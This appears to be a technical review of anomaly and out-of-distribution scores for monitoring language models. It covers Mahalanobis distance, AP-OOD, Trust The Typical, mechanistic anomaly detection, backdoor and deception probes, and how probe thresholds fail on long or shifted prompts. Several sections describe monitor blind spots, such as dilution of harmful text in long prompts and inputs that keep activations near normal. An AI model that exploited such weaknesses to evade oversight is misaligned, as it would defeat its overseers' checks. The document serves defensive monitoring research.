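A few very large values can distort even a well-estimated covariance. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 in 1% of benign prompts and close to 0 in the others. Its standard deviation is then about 100. Each spike adds 99 to the prompt's squared distance, whereas a shift from 0 to 50, which never happens in ordinary use, adds only 0.16. The rare spikes therefore cause false alarms and hide smaller changes in the same coordinate. They distort plain Euclidean distance even more, because a single spike adds about a million to its square.

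Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied the related problem of vectors whose lengths vary widely, which breaks the Gaussian assumption. Dividing each vector by its length improved Mahalanobis scores across 44 image models. However, this discards the length, which may be informative, and it doesn't fix a spike in one coordinate. If a spike makes the length about 1,000, dividing by it shrinks all the other coordinates to almost nothing. Clipping the coordinate at a fixed maximum handles a spike better, but it treats every value above the maximum as equal. If the spikes occur only at particular tokens, such as the first one in the prompt, the operator can leave those tokens out.

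### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

Nearest-neighbour scores don't require a covariance estimate. The operator stores every reference vector and scores a new one by its distance to the $k$-th closest, where $k$ might be 10. This assumes only that an ordinary input resembles some stored inputs. In the two-dimensional example, a large reference set has many points around (10, 0) and almost none around (0, 5), so (0, 5) correctly scores as more unusual. The method is also easy to update, because adding a few dozen prompts from a harmless new task immediately lowers the scores of similar prompts. However, harmful prompts that get into the store also lower the scores of prompts like them.

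The distance between neighbours can vary a lot within one service. Password-reset requests are nearly identical, while requests for short stories are not, so a single distance threshold may suit neither. The local outlier factor compares the spacing around a new vector with the spacing around its neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{R(x)}{R(o)}$$

$N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ reference vectors nearest to $x$. $R(p)$ is the average distance from a vector $p$ to its own $k$ nearest reference vectors. If $p$ is closer to a neighbour than that neighbour is to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, the average uses the larger distance. If $R(x)$ is 3 and the neighbours each have an $R$ of 1, the local outlier factor is 3. If the hidden state for a short-story request and its neighbours all have an $R$ of 6, the factor is 1, which is normal.

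Both methods rely on plain distance, which large coordinates can dominate. Ganguly and colleagues tried to adapt a neighbour method to the local shape of the data by estimating a covariance around each point. In high dimensions, the regions this produced became extremely elongated, the distances became unstable, and computing them took too long for large datasets.

### Learned densities and unseen features

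A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation $f$ from hidden states to a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. Because the transformation is reversible, it gives a probability density for every hidden state:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space around $x$. A low density means an unusual state. A flow can fit curved shapes and several clusters, but it needs enough data to learn them, and hidden states from the empty space inside the shell may still get a high density. Johnston and colleagues trained a flow on an unmodified model's activations and used it to compute both the density and a Mahalanobis distance on the transformed vectors. Simpler models can also work. Li and colleagues found that mixtures of several Gaussians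 did not significantly improve on a single Gaussian.

Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, give a score that a person can inspect. Many of the features correspond to recognisable topics or patterns. Johnston and colleagues scored a new input by counting its active features that had never been active in the reference set. An analyst can look up which features raised this score, but can't do the same with a distance of 70.

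The count of new features misses unusual inputs that activate familiar features in a new combination or at a new strength. It also depends heavily on the size of the reference set. A harmless feature that appears in one prompt in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000 prompts and about a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 10,000. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so many harmless but rare ones will look new.

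### AP-OOD

Most of these scores take one vector per prompt, often an average over its tokens, and averaging can hide what is unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy example. Every ordinary text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them.

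Li and colleagues scored each token separately and added the results, which keeps this information. But the total grows with the length of the text, and they found that rare tokens score as unusual in the lower layers regardless of context.

AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to weight. It uses $M$ learned vectors $w_j$, each of which produces its own weighted average of the token states $z_s$:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\sum_s a_{js}\,(w_j \cdot z_s) - \mu_j\right)^2, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta w_j \cdot z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta w_j \cdot z_t}}$$

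The weight $a_{js}$ is larger for tokens that point in the same direction as $w_j$, and $\beta$ controls how much direction matters. Applying the same weighting to all tokens in the reference set gives $\mu_j$. Training makes the distances of reference texts small, with a penalty that keeps the vectors $w_j$ from shrinking to zero. When $\beta$ is 0, every token counts equally, and if there are also as many vectors as dimensions, the score becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

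In the toy case, with a single vector $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of an ordinary text give products of 2 and −2, weighted 98% and 2%, so the weighted average is about 1.93. Both tokens of an unusual text give 0, so their average is also 0. The squared distance is about 0 for ordinary texts and 3.7 for unusual ones.

Hofmann and colleagues trained their method on 100,000 texts. Storing every token's state for that many 500-token prompts would take about 410 gigabytes per layer. Scoring a batch of 32 texts took 6.58 milliseconds, compared with 0.52 for Mahalanobis distance and 28.43 for running the part of the model that reads the input. Most of their tests used summarisation and translation models, and the one language model built like today's chat models had only 160 million parameters.

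### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues' method uses three separate sentence encoders, small models that turn a text into a vector, rather than the monitored model's hidden states. It compares each text's vectors with those for about 40,000 safe prompts.

For each encoder, the method draws a ball around every reference prompt that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts, and records whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and what share of the reference prompts it contains. These four measurements give 12 numbers across the three encoders. A mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ordinary examples, combines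 them into a single score.

Half of these numbers depend on which other prompts are in the batch, so the same request can score differently at different times of day. An operator could fix this by always comparing new prompts with the same stored batch. Dropping those numbers is a poor option, because false alarms rose sharply when Ganguly and colleagues did so.

The method took between 60 and 155 milliseconds to check finished texts in batches of up to 64. Checking answers every 20 tokens during generation added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. A model update doesn't change the encoders' vectors for users' prompts, which is an advantage. But the method uses only text, so it can't detect a change in the model's internal processing that leaves the text looking ordinary.

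### What to store and what to recompute

The table assumes hidden states of 4,096 numbers, 10,000 reference prompts and an autoencoder with 65,536 features. Matrices use 32 bits per number; reference vectors and autoencoder weights use 16.

| Score | Assumption about ordinary inputs | Storage | Multiplications per scored vector | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One Gaussian cluster | 67 MB | 17 million | Refit mean and covariance |
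| Mahalanobis, 120 directions | Useful variation lies in the leading directions | 2 MB | 0.5 million | Refit and choose directions again |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distinct from background text | 134 MB | 34 million | Refit both sets |
| Nearest neighbours | Close to stored examples | 82 MB | 41 million | Rerun all reference prompts |
| Local outlier factor | As closely spaced as their neighbours | 82 MB plus spacings | 41 million | Rerun prompts and recompute spacings |
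| Normalizing flow | A shape the network can learn | Network weights | One pass through the flow | Retrain the flow |
| Unseen features | Only features already seen | 537 MB | 268 million | Rebuild the list, perhaps retrain the autoencoder |
| AP-OOD | Weighted token averages stay near the reference values | 67 MB | 17 million per token | Retrain on token states |
| Trust The Typical | Close to safe text in three encoders | Encoders and 40,000 prompts' vectors | Three encoder passes and a search | Nothing for prompts; check scores on new outputs |

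A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. Most of these scores add well under 1% to that, and even the autoencoder adds only about 3%. Refitting after a model update takes more computation, because every score that uses hidden states requires rerunning the reference prompts and setting a new threshold.

The autoencoder may still work after a small update to the model. Johnston and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original model to read fine-tuned versions of it. A new release with different internal coordinates would need a new autoencoder.

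Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, avoid a reference set entirely. They argue that a language model's training data are too large and varied to summarise, and that a small sample gives biased estimates. An operator has less reason to worry about this, since a monitor's baseline should describe the service's own traffic rather than everything the model learned from. Their scores use the model's output weights, which assign each possible next token its own vector. One of them measures how far the final hidden state would have to move before a different token became the most likely:

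$$\frac{|(w_{\hat c} - w_c)\cdot z + (b_{\hat c} - b_c)|}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c\rVert}$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state, $\hat c$ is the most likely token, $c$ is an alternative, and $w$ and $b$ are their output weights and biases. A small distance means that the model is close to predicting $c$ instead. The full score averages this distance over many alternatives and divides by the hidden state's distance from a centre estimated from the output weights. After an update, the score uses the new model's weights, so only the threshold needs resetting. But the score measures uncertainty about the next token, so it can miss a very unusual request that the model is quite certain how to continue.

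## How well unusual-state scores find real anomalies

All of these scores rest on the assumption that when something goes wrong in a model, its hidden states move away from those of ordinary use. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results vary a lot with the model, the task and what counts as an anomaly.

### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, set out the underlying idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Its example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. If a robber is going to swap in a perfect fake, the model should predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means detecting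 this change in the reason for the prediction.

ARC points out that a model may handle an outlier normally and an innocuous input abnormally, so detecting odd inputs is different from detecting abnormal processing. The first request in Welsh from the earlier example is an outlier, but the model may answer it just as it would in English.

Applying the idea directly would require an explanation of why the model normally produces its outputs, and a way to check whether that explanation covers a new output. ARC wrote that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so most experiments have instead recorded hidden states on trusted examples and measured how far new hidden states are from those.

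### Tests on quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for testing how well unusual-state scores find real anomalies in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule when it contained Bob. Under Bob's rule, for example, a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. Bob's rule often gives the right answer by luck, so a correct answer alone doesn't reveal which rule the model used.

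The detector had to tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter of the questions, using a reference set that contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict the answer, and used the Mahalanobis distance of the combined probe outputs as the score. The average AUROC was about 0.95 with the best types of probe, and close to 1 on most tasks where the models had clearly learned both ways of answering.

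However, every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by reacting to a different name. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind these experiments, made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used 12 new names of each kind. The original method did significantly worse on this version. The best score for single inputs, a Mahalanobis distance on hidden states, averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B.

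Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the best detector's AUROC for six of their tasks.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
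| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector was effective across all models and tasks. The "best" columns also overstate the performance an operator could expect, because an operator without examples of the anomaly can't know which detector and layer to pick.

Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was no anomaly to detect. The science questions were also flawed because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard one. Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, but the average detector still did no better than chance, or barely better.

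### Why the distance between centres mattered

The best predictor of success was how far apart the hidden states for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer with

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two average hidden states, and the denominator is the total variance of all the hidden states, summed over every direction. No detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

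A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the hidden states have 4,096 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1. If $S$ is 0.01, the squared distance between the centres is about 41, so they are 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe trained on labelled examples could separate Alice from Bob almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight, including those that don't separate them. Its square averages 4,096 for Alice and 4,137 for Bob, with a standard deviation of about 91 for each, which gives an AUROC of only about 0.62. If $S$ is 0.1, the gap between the averages is ten times larger and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, but the results fall in roughly this range.

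An operator can't calculate $S$ before an anomaly has occurred, because the calculation requires examples of the anomaly. The model's outputs don't predict $S$ well either. In a later update, EleutherAI reported that the separation between Alice's and Bob's outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the separation between their hidden states. A model's answers can apparently change a great deal without its average hidden state changing much.

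### Scoring a whole batch

Detectors did better when they could use a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. The most successful batch score, quantum entropy, rescales the hidden states so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test batch varies most. Johnston and colleagues found that it averaged 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance on single inputs. On Llama the figures were 0.79 and 0.74.

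The batch helps because it shows which direction matters. In the simplified example with $S$ at 0.01, a batch that is half Alice and half Bob has a variance of about 11 along the line between their centres and 1 in every other direction. If only 1% of the batch is Bob, the variance along that line is about 1.4, which is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Harmful requests usually make up much less than 1% of live traffic.

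Bob also follows a single rule in each task, so his hidden states tend to move in the same direction. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind. Using a batch doesn't guarantee better results either, since two other batch methods averaged 0.83 and 0.78 on Mistral. A score that needs many examples of an anomaly also can't be used to stop the first one.

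### More mechanistic features

Hidden states show what a model has computed but not which parts of the computation produced the answer, so Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution patching. This method estimates how much the answer would change if the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) were replaced by its average, which is closer to ARC's question about reasons. With the local outlier factor, detectors using these estimated effects averaged 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for those using plain hidden states. On Llama they did worse, at 0.730 against 0.762. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help.

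Sparse autoencoders and normalizing flows didn't help either. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC for counting unseen autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99 with the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance, which isn't surprising because both methods start from the same hidden states. The correlation for attribution was lower, at 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where methods based on hidden states failed completely. It may therefore be useful as a second check, although it did worse overall.

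The flow's own density score averaged only 0.58 on Llama. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts moved the hidden states away from those the flow had learned. It has since given this line of work a lower priority.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results from a method that doesn't compare hidden states. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records how strongly the model still supports its original answer to the new input and how well the model does on trusted examples. If the same mechanism produces both, these two measurements should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer.

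One method was tested on language models with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even in models deliberately altered to defeat detectors that read hidden states. The method takes a lot of computation because every new input has to go through many altered copies of the model. Backdoors may also be an easy case. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor is detectable because it must depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal behaviour. Unwanted behaviour that shares most of its internal mechanisms with normal behaviour might be harder to detect.

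### Unusual but harmless

Most tests of out-of-distribution scores don't involve harm. Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summarisation model trained on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles. The anomalies were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and summaries of casual conversations. With a threshold that let 95% of ordinary texts through, AP-OOD missed 4.67% of the anomalies, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. The improvement was much smaller on English-to-French translation with the WMT15 dataset, where AP-OOD missed 70.37% and the best earlier method, perplexity, missed 77.08%. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's output is under the model's own predictions, and it can be computed without hidden states.

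These results are useful for detecting when a summariser is outside its training, but less encouraging for detecting misuse. AP-OOD missed only 12.88% of the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so a misuse monitor with the same threshold would raise false alarms on about 87% of them. A more sensitive detector of unusual text would raise even more.

The quirky models show the same problem in two ways. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 when Bob's rule gave the correct answer and 0.79 when it didn't. ARC's definition counts a correct answer given for the wrong reason as an anomaly, even though it doesn't harm the user. The published AUROCs also compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, which hides any shift between easy and hard questions. In EleutherAI's plots for city populations, Alice's hard questions were clearly separated from the easy ones in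 the reference set. Mallen and colleagues warn that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold, since one set on easy questions might flag honest answers to hard ones.

### Harmful but ordinary

Ganguly and colleagues tested Trust The Typical directly on harmful text, using 18 benchmarks. The method doesn't read a model's hidden states, so the results are only indirect evidence about them. The table gives results for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine. The last column is the share of safe texts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

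| Benchmark | AUROC | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 87.6% |

The strongest results may partly reflect differences in writing style. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from collections of instructions for AI assistants. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector could tell them from instructions without recognising anything offensive. Harmful requests that read like ordinary questions lack this difference in style, which may explain the weak results at the bottom of the table.

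Several older scores did worse than chance. When Ganguly and colleagues applied the relative Mahalanobis distance to one encoder's vectors on AdvBench, its AUROC was 0.36, which means harmful instructions usually looked more typical than safe ones.

No method that Ganguly and colleagues tried did significantly better than chance on hh-rlhf, a dataset that pairs preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts. They used the preferred answers as the safe reference set, but many of these contained profanity, and the two answers in a pair were often nearly identical. But they detected HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-sounding questions from a student, with an AUROC of 0.98. An innocent tone therefore doesn't necessarily make a request look typical, though the rewritten questions may share recognisable phrasing that a different disguise would avoid.

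An attacker who knows about a hidden-state monitor can also try to defeat it. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which attackers found inputs that caused harmful behaviour while keeping the model's activations close to normal. Llama's results on populations and sentiment suggest that this can happen without an attacker, since nobody had trained the model to evade detection.

### Wrong answers and the value of hidden states

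Wrong answers are another kind of anomaly, and researchers can label them easily. Liu and colleagues tested whether a hidden state's distance from the point where the model would choose a different token could identify wrong answers. They used CSQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). On Llama 3.2 3B, the distance had AUROCs of 0.69, 0.76 and 0.76 respectively, compared with 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73 for perplexity. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.62, 0.72 and 0.72.

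The improvement over perplexity is consistent, but an AUROC of 0.72 still means that a correct answer looks more suspicious than a wrong one in 28% of pairs. Some other output-only methods came close. On GSM8K with Qwen, checking an answer against several sampled ones gave 0.76, though it took much more computation. Liu and colleagues add that their method's advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

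Hidden states may look more valuable than they are when they are compared with only one output score at a time. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a stronger comparison from five kinds of information: the chosen answer, its format, its text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added a probe on hidden states. In one task, the model had to recall identifiers from public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an error was an identifier that didn't exist. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The multiple-choice rows below use the version that includes the model's full response.

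| Model and task | Outputs and prompt | Hidden states alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states alone did much better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but adding them to the outputs helped much less on identifiers, where the outputs already contained most of the same information. On Qwen, the identifier text alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

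The gain of 0.004 is small partly because there was little left to improve. For Llama, adding hidden states reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs by about 14% on identifiers and 17% on multiple choice, so the two gains are closer in relative terms. The output baseline also needs several answers to the same prompt, while a probe needs only one. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the token probabilities and repeated answers, adding hidden states helped more, but the combined detector performed worse than it had with them.

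The probes learned from labelled errors. A score that only measures distance from normal doesn't use those labels, so it would probably add less. The results also cover only factual mistakes in two cybersecurity tasks. Hidden states might add more for detecting something the output doesn't reveal, such as an intention to deceive.

### Alarms as a reason to look closer

One could argue that these scores only need to identify cases that deserve a closer look, not prove harm. Johnston and colleagues suggest using a flag to discard a training example or start an investigation, and Keenan and colleagues would pass flagged cases to researchers who study the model's internal workings. Mallen and colleagues argue that even a mediocre score can help if its mistakes differ from those of the other checks.

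A second check handles harmless alarms well if it takes little enough compute. The service described earlier receives a million benign requests and 100 harmful ones a day. At the false-alarm rate for OffensEval, a monitor would catch 95 of the harmful requests and send about 20,000 benign ones for a second check, which a small language model could easily handle. At the rate for JailbreakBench, it would send about 454,000 benign ones, and the operator might do better to run the second check on every request. False alarms matter less when discarding training examples, because losing 1% of the harmless ones has little effect.

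Using an unusual-state score to choose which requests get a second check doesn't help with harmful requests that produce ordinary states, because the second check never receives them. If a score detects some attack no better than chance, reviewing the top-scoring 1% of requests will find about 1% of those attacks, the same as reviewing a random 1%. Operators who use such a score should therefore also send some low-scoring requests to the second check, both to catch some of the harmful requests the score misses and to estimate how many it misses.

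Even a correct alarm may not be enough. ARC hopes that developers could respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that caused the alarm. But ARC notes that this might fail if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody could tell whether the flagged output was good or bad.

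## Testing the baseline on other tasks, prompt styles and lengths

A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on the reference set can give a very different rate on other benign inputs. An operator can measure the difference before launch by keeping the model, probe and threshold fixed and changing only the inputs. The Gemini study is the best published example because it used real traffic and a wide range of prompt lengths.

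### The Gemini tests

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and set each threshold on other short prompts. Besides the change of Google product described earlier, the topic changed, because the ordinary prompts in the test all involved coding and none of those used for the threshold did.

The long benign prompts were coding requests from the short test set with whole code repositories added before or after them, up to about a million tokens. Because the same kind of request appears at both lengths, the comparison nearly isolates the effect of length. The long attacks were built similarly from a separate set of harmful requests.

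| Classifier | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
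| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns the weights in training. The two Gemini models classify the prompt directly from its text. Each probe has its own threshold, which minimises a weighted sum of errors, so the useful comparison is between short and long prompts within a row.

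On long prompts, the first two probes missed nearly every attack but also raised fewer false alarms, so an operator who checked only false alarms would think they were working well. The third probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

### Why length moves the scores

Suppose a prompt of $n$ tokens contains $m$ harmful tokens that each score $a$, and every other token scores $b$. The plain average is

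$$s = b + \frac{m}{n}(a-b)$$

If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1 and the alarm threshold is 0, a 200-token prompt averages 2 and raises an alarm. The same harmful passage in a 900,000-token prompt gives an average of −0.9993, only 0.0007 above that of a harmless prompt. In this example, the monitor misses the attack in any prompt longer than 600 tokens. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because ordinary variation between code repositories would be much larger than 0.0007.

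Attention weights delay this dilution but don't prevent it. If each harmful token's attention score is higher than the others' by $g$, the harmful passage receives this share of the total weight:

$$\frac{m e^{g}}{m e^{g} + (n-m)}$$

With $g = 5$, the 100 harmful tokens get 99% of the weight in the 200-token prompt and 1.6% in the 900,000-token one. They would need a $g$ of about 9.1 to get half the weight in the long prompt, and training only on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such a large gap.

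A maximum has the opposite problem. If a short benign prompt has probability $p$ of containing a passage that scores above the threshold, a prompt as long as $k$ independent short ones has probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For the third probe in the table, $p$ is 1.88%. The study's short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, so a 900,000-token prompt is at least 90 times as long. With $k = 90$, the formula gives 82%. The measured rate was 44%, which still made a threshold set on short prompts useless for long ones. That rate corresponds to a $k$ of about 31, probably because passages from the same repository resemble each other.

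The size of the effect is hard to predict from a probe's design. Kramár and colleagues trained the third probe with attention weights and switched to a maximum only after training. A probe that also used maxima during training flagged 7.76% of long benign prompts. A larger version, which added up the maxima of 20 learned scores, flagged 82.14%. Results for this family of probes also varied widely between training runs, so an operator has to test the specific probe it will deploy.

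### What the remedies bought

The selected probe's short windows limit dilution, and averaging within each window makes a single odd token less likely to cause an alarm. The probe therefore caught nearly all the long attacks without training on any long examples. Its false-positive rate was slightly higher on long prompts than on short ones, but only 10 of the 812 long benign prompts raised an alarm, so the difference could be due to chance.

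Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, though the extra demand applies only to training. The hidden states of a single million-token prompt take about 8 gigabytes per layer at 4,096 numbers per token, so the training data don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The probe trained on long prompts also wasn't better on every kind of input. It missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 26% for the selected probe.

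Setting a threshold on long prompts takes much less work, because the operator only has to score them. But the data set had 202 long benign prompts outside the test set, fewer than the 299 needed to guarantee a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

The third remedy is to defer uncertain cases to a language model. The probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above another, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues give the share of deferred queries as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The methods' error ranges mostly overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

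Deferring uncertain cases to a second classifier can't catch an attack that the probe confidently labels harmless, and dilution tends to cause that mistake. The second classifier may also miss more attacks when they are long. Flash Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the study, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

### From synthetic prompts to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues changed the source of the text as well as its topic. They trained probes on roughly 8,000 prompts that GPT-4o wrote to describe situations with high or low stakes, then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, requests to use software tools, and text about mental health. The best probes had an average AUROC of about 0.92. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

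Tests within the synthetic data gave little indication of this. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on prompts with one tone, style, language or length and tested them on prompts with another, and none of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But the prompts were only about 20 to 200 words long, and one model had written them all.

On the outside datasets, the probes mostly underestimated the stakes, and by different amounts in different datasets, so the same score could correspond to different stakes. They did particularly poorly on mental health, for reasons that McKenzie and colleagues couldn't explain. Single words could also mislead them. One probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was missing.

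Adding 32 labelled prompts from the target dataset to the training data noticeably improved the average AUROC, and the synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. But retraining changes the scores, so the operator also has to set the threshold again.

### A threshold from ordinary chat

Researchers often set a threshold on ordinary chat and then apply it to other tasks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe to tell whether a model had been told to answer honestly or deceptively. They set the threshold so that 1% of replies in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, reached it. They applied it to role-play and other situations in which a model might deceive, and reported catching 96% of the deceptive role-play replies.

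Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the replies. When they set the threshold on reply averages instead, detection fell to 73.2%.

Detection fell because the correct threshold was higher than the old one, which means that more than 1% of Alpaca replies had reached the old one. Length may be the reason, because a three-token reply can easily have an extreme average. Such a reply adds only three scores to a pool of tokens, but counts as a full reply when the operator measures false alarms.

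Even a correctly calculated Alpaca threshold is valid only for replies like those in Alpaca. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes of this type often flag harmless fiction and role-play. A writing service that used the Alpaca threshold could therefore have a false alarm rate far above 1%.

Cooney and colleagues applied the same rule to models they had fine-tuned to conceal a belief or behaviour, training a new probe for each model. The AUROC was 0.75, down from 0.91 for models instructed to lie about trivia, and the median balanced accuracy was 0.52, down from 0.85. Much of the drop in balanced accuracy is probably not a threshold failure, because the probes' weaker ranking and the strict false-alarm target could explain most of it. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy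 of at most 0.68, and a threshold with exactly 1% false alarms would give only about 0.54.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured rankings and thresholds separately in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. Their score uses attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B rather than hidden states, but it raises the same problem. They trained it on BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful and safe prompts, and tested it on paraphrases and on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised attacks.

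On WildJailbreak, the AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Moving the threshold using labelled WildJailbreak prompts raised the F1 score to 0.664. On paraphrases, the AUROC was 0.858 and the F1 score was 0.734, or 0.769 with a new threshold.

F1 exaggerates the problem because it also depends on how common harmful prompts are. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the datasets to have equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, the best threshold from BeaverTails scored 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible score of 0.796. Some of the original loss also came from applying a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to uncalibrated scores.

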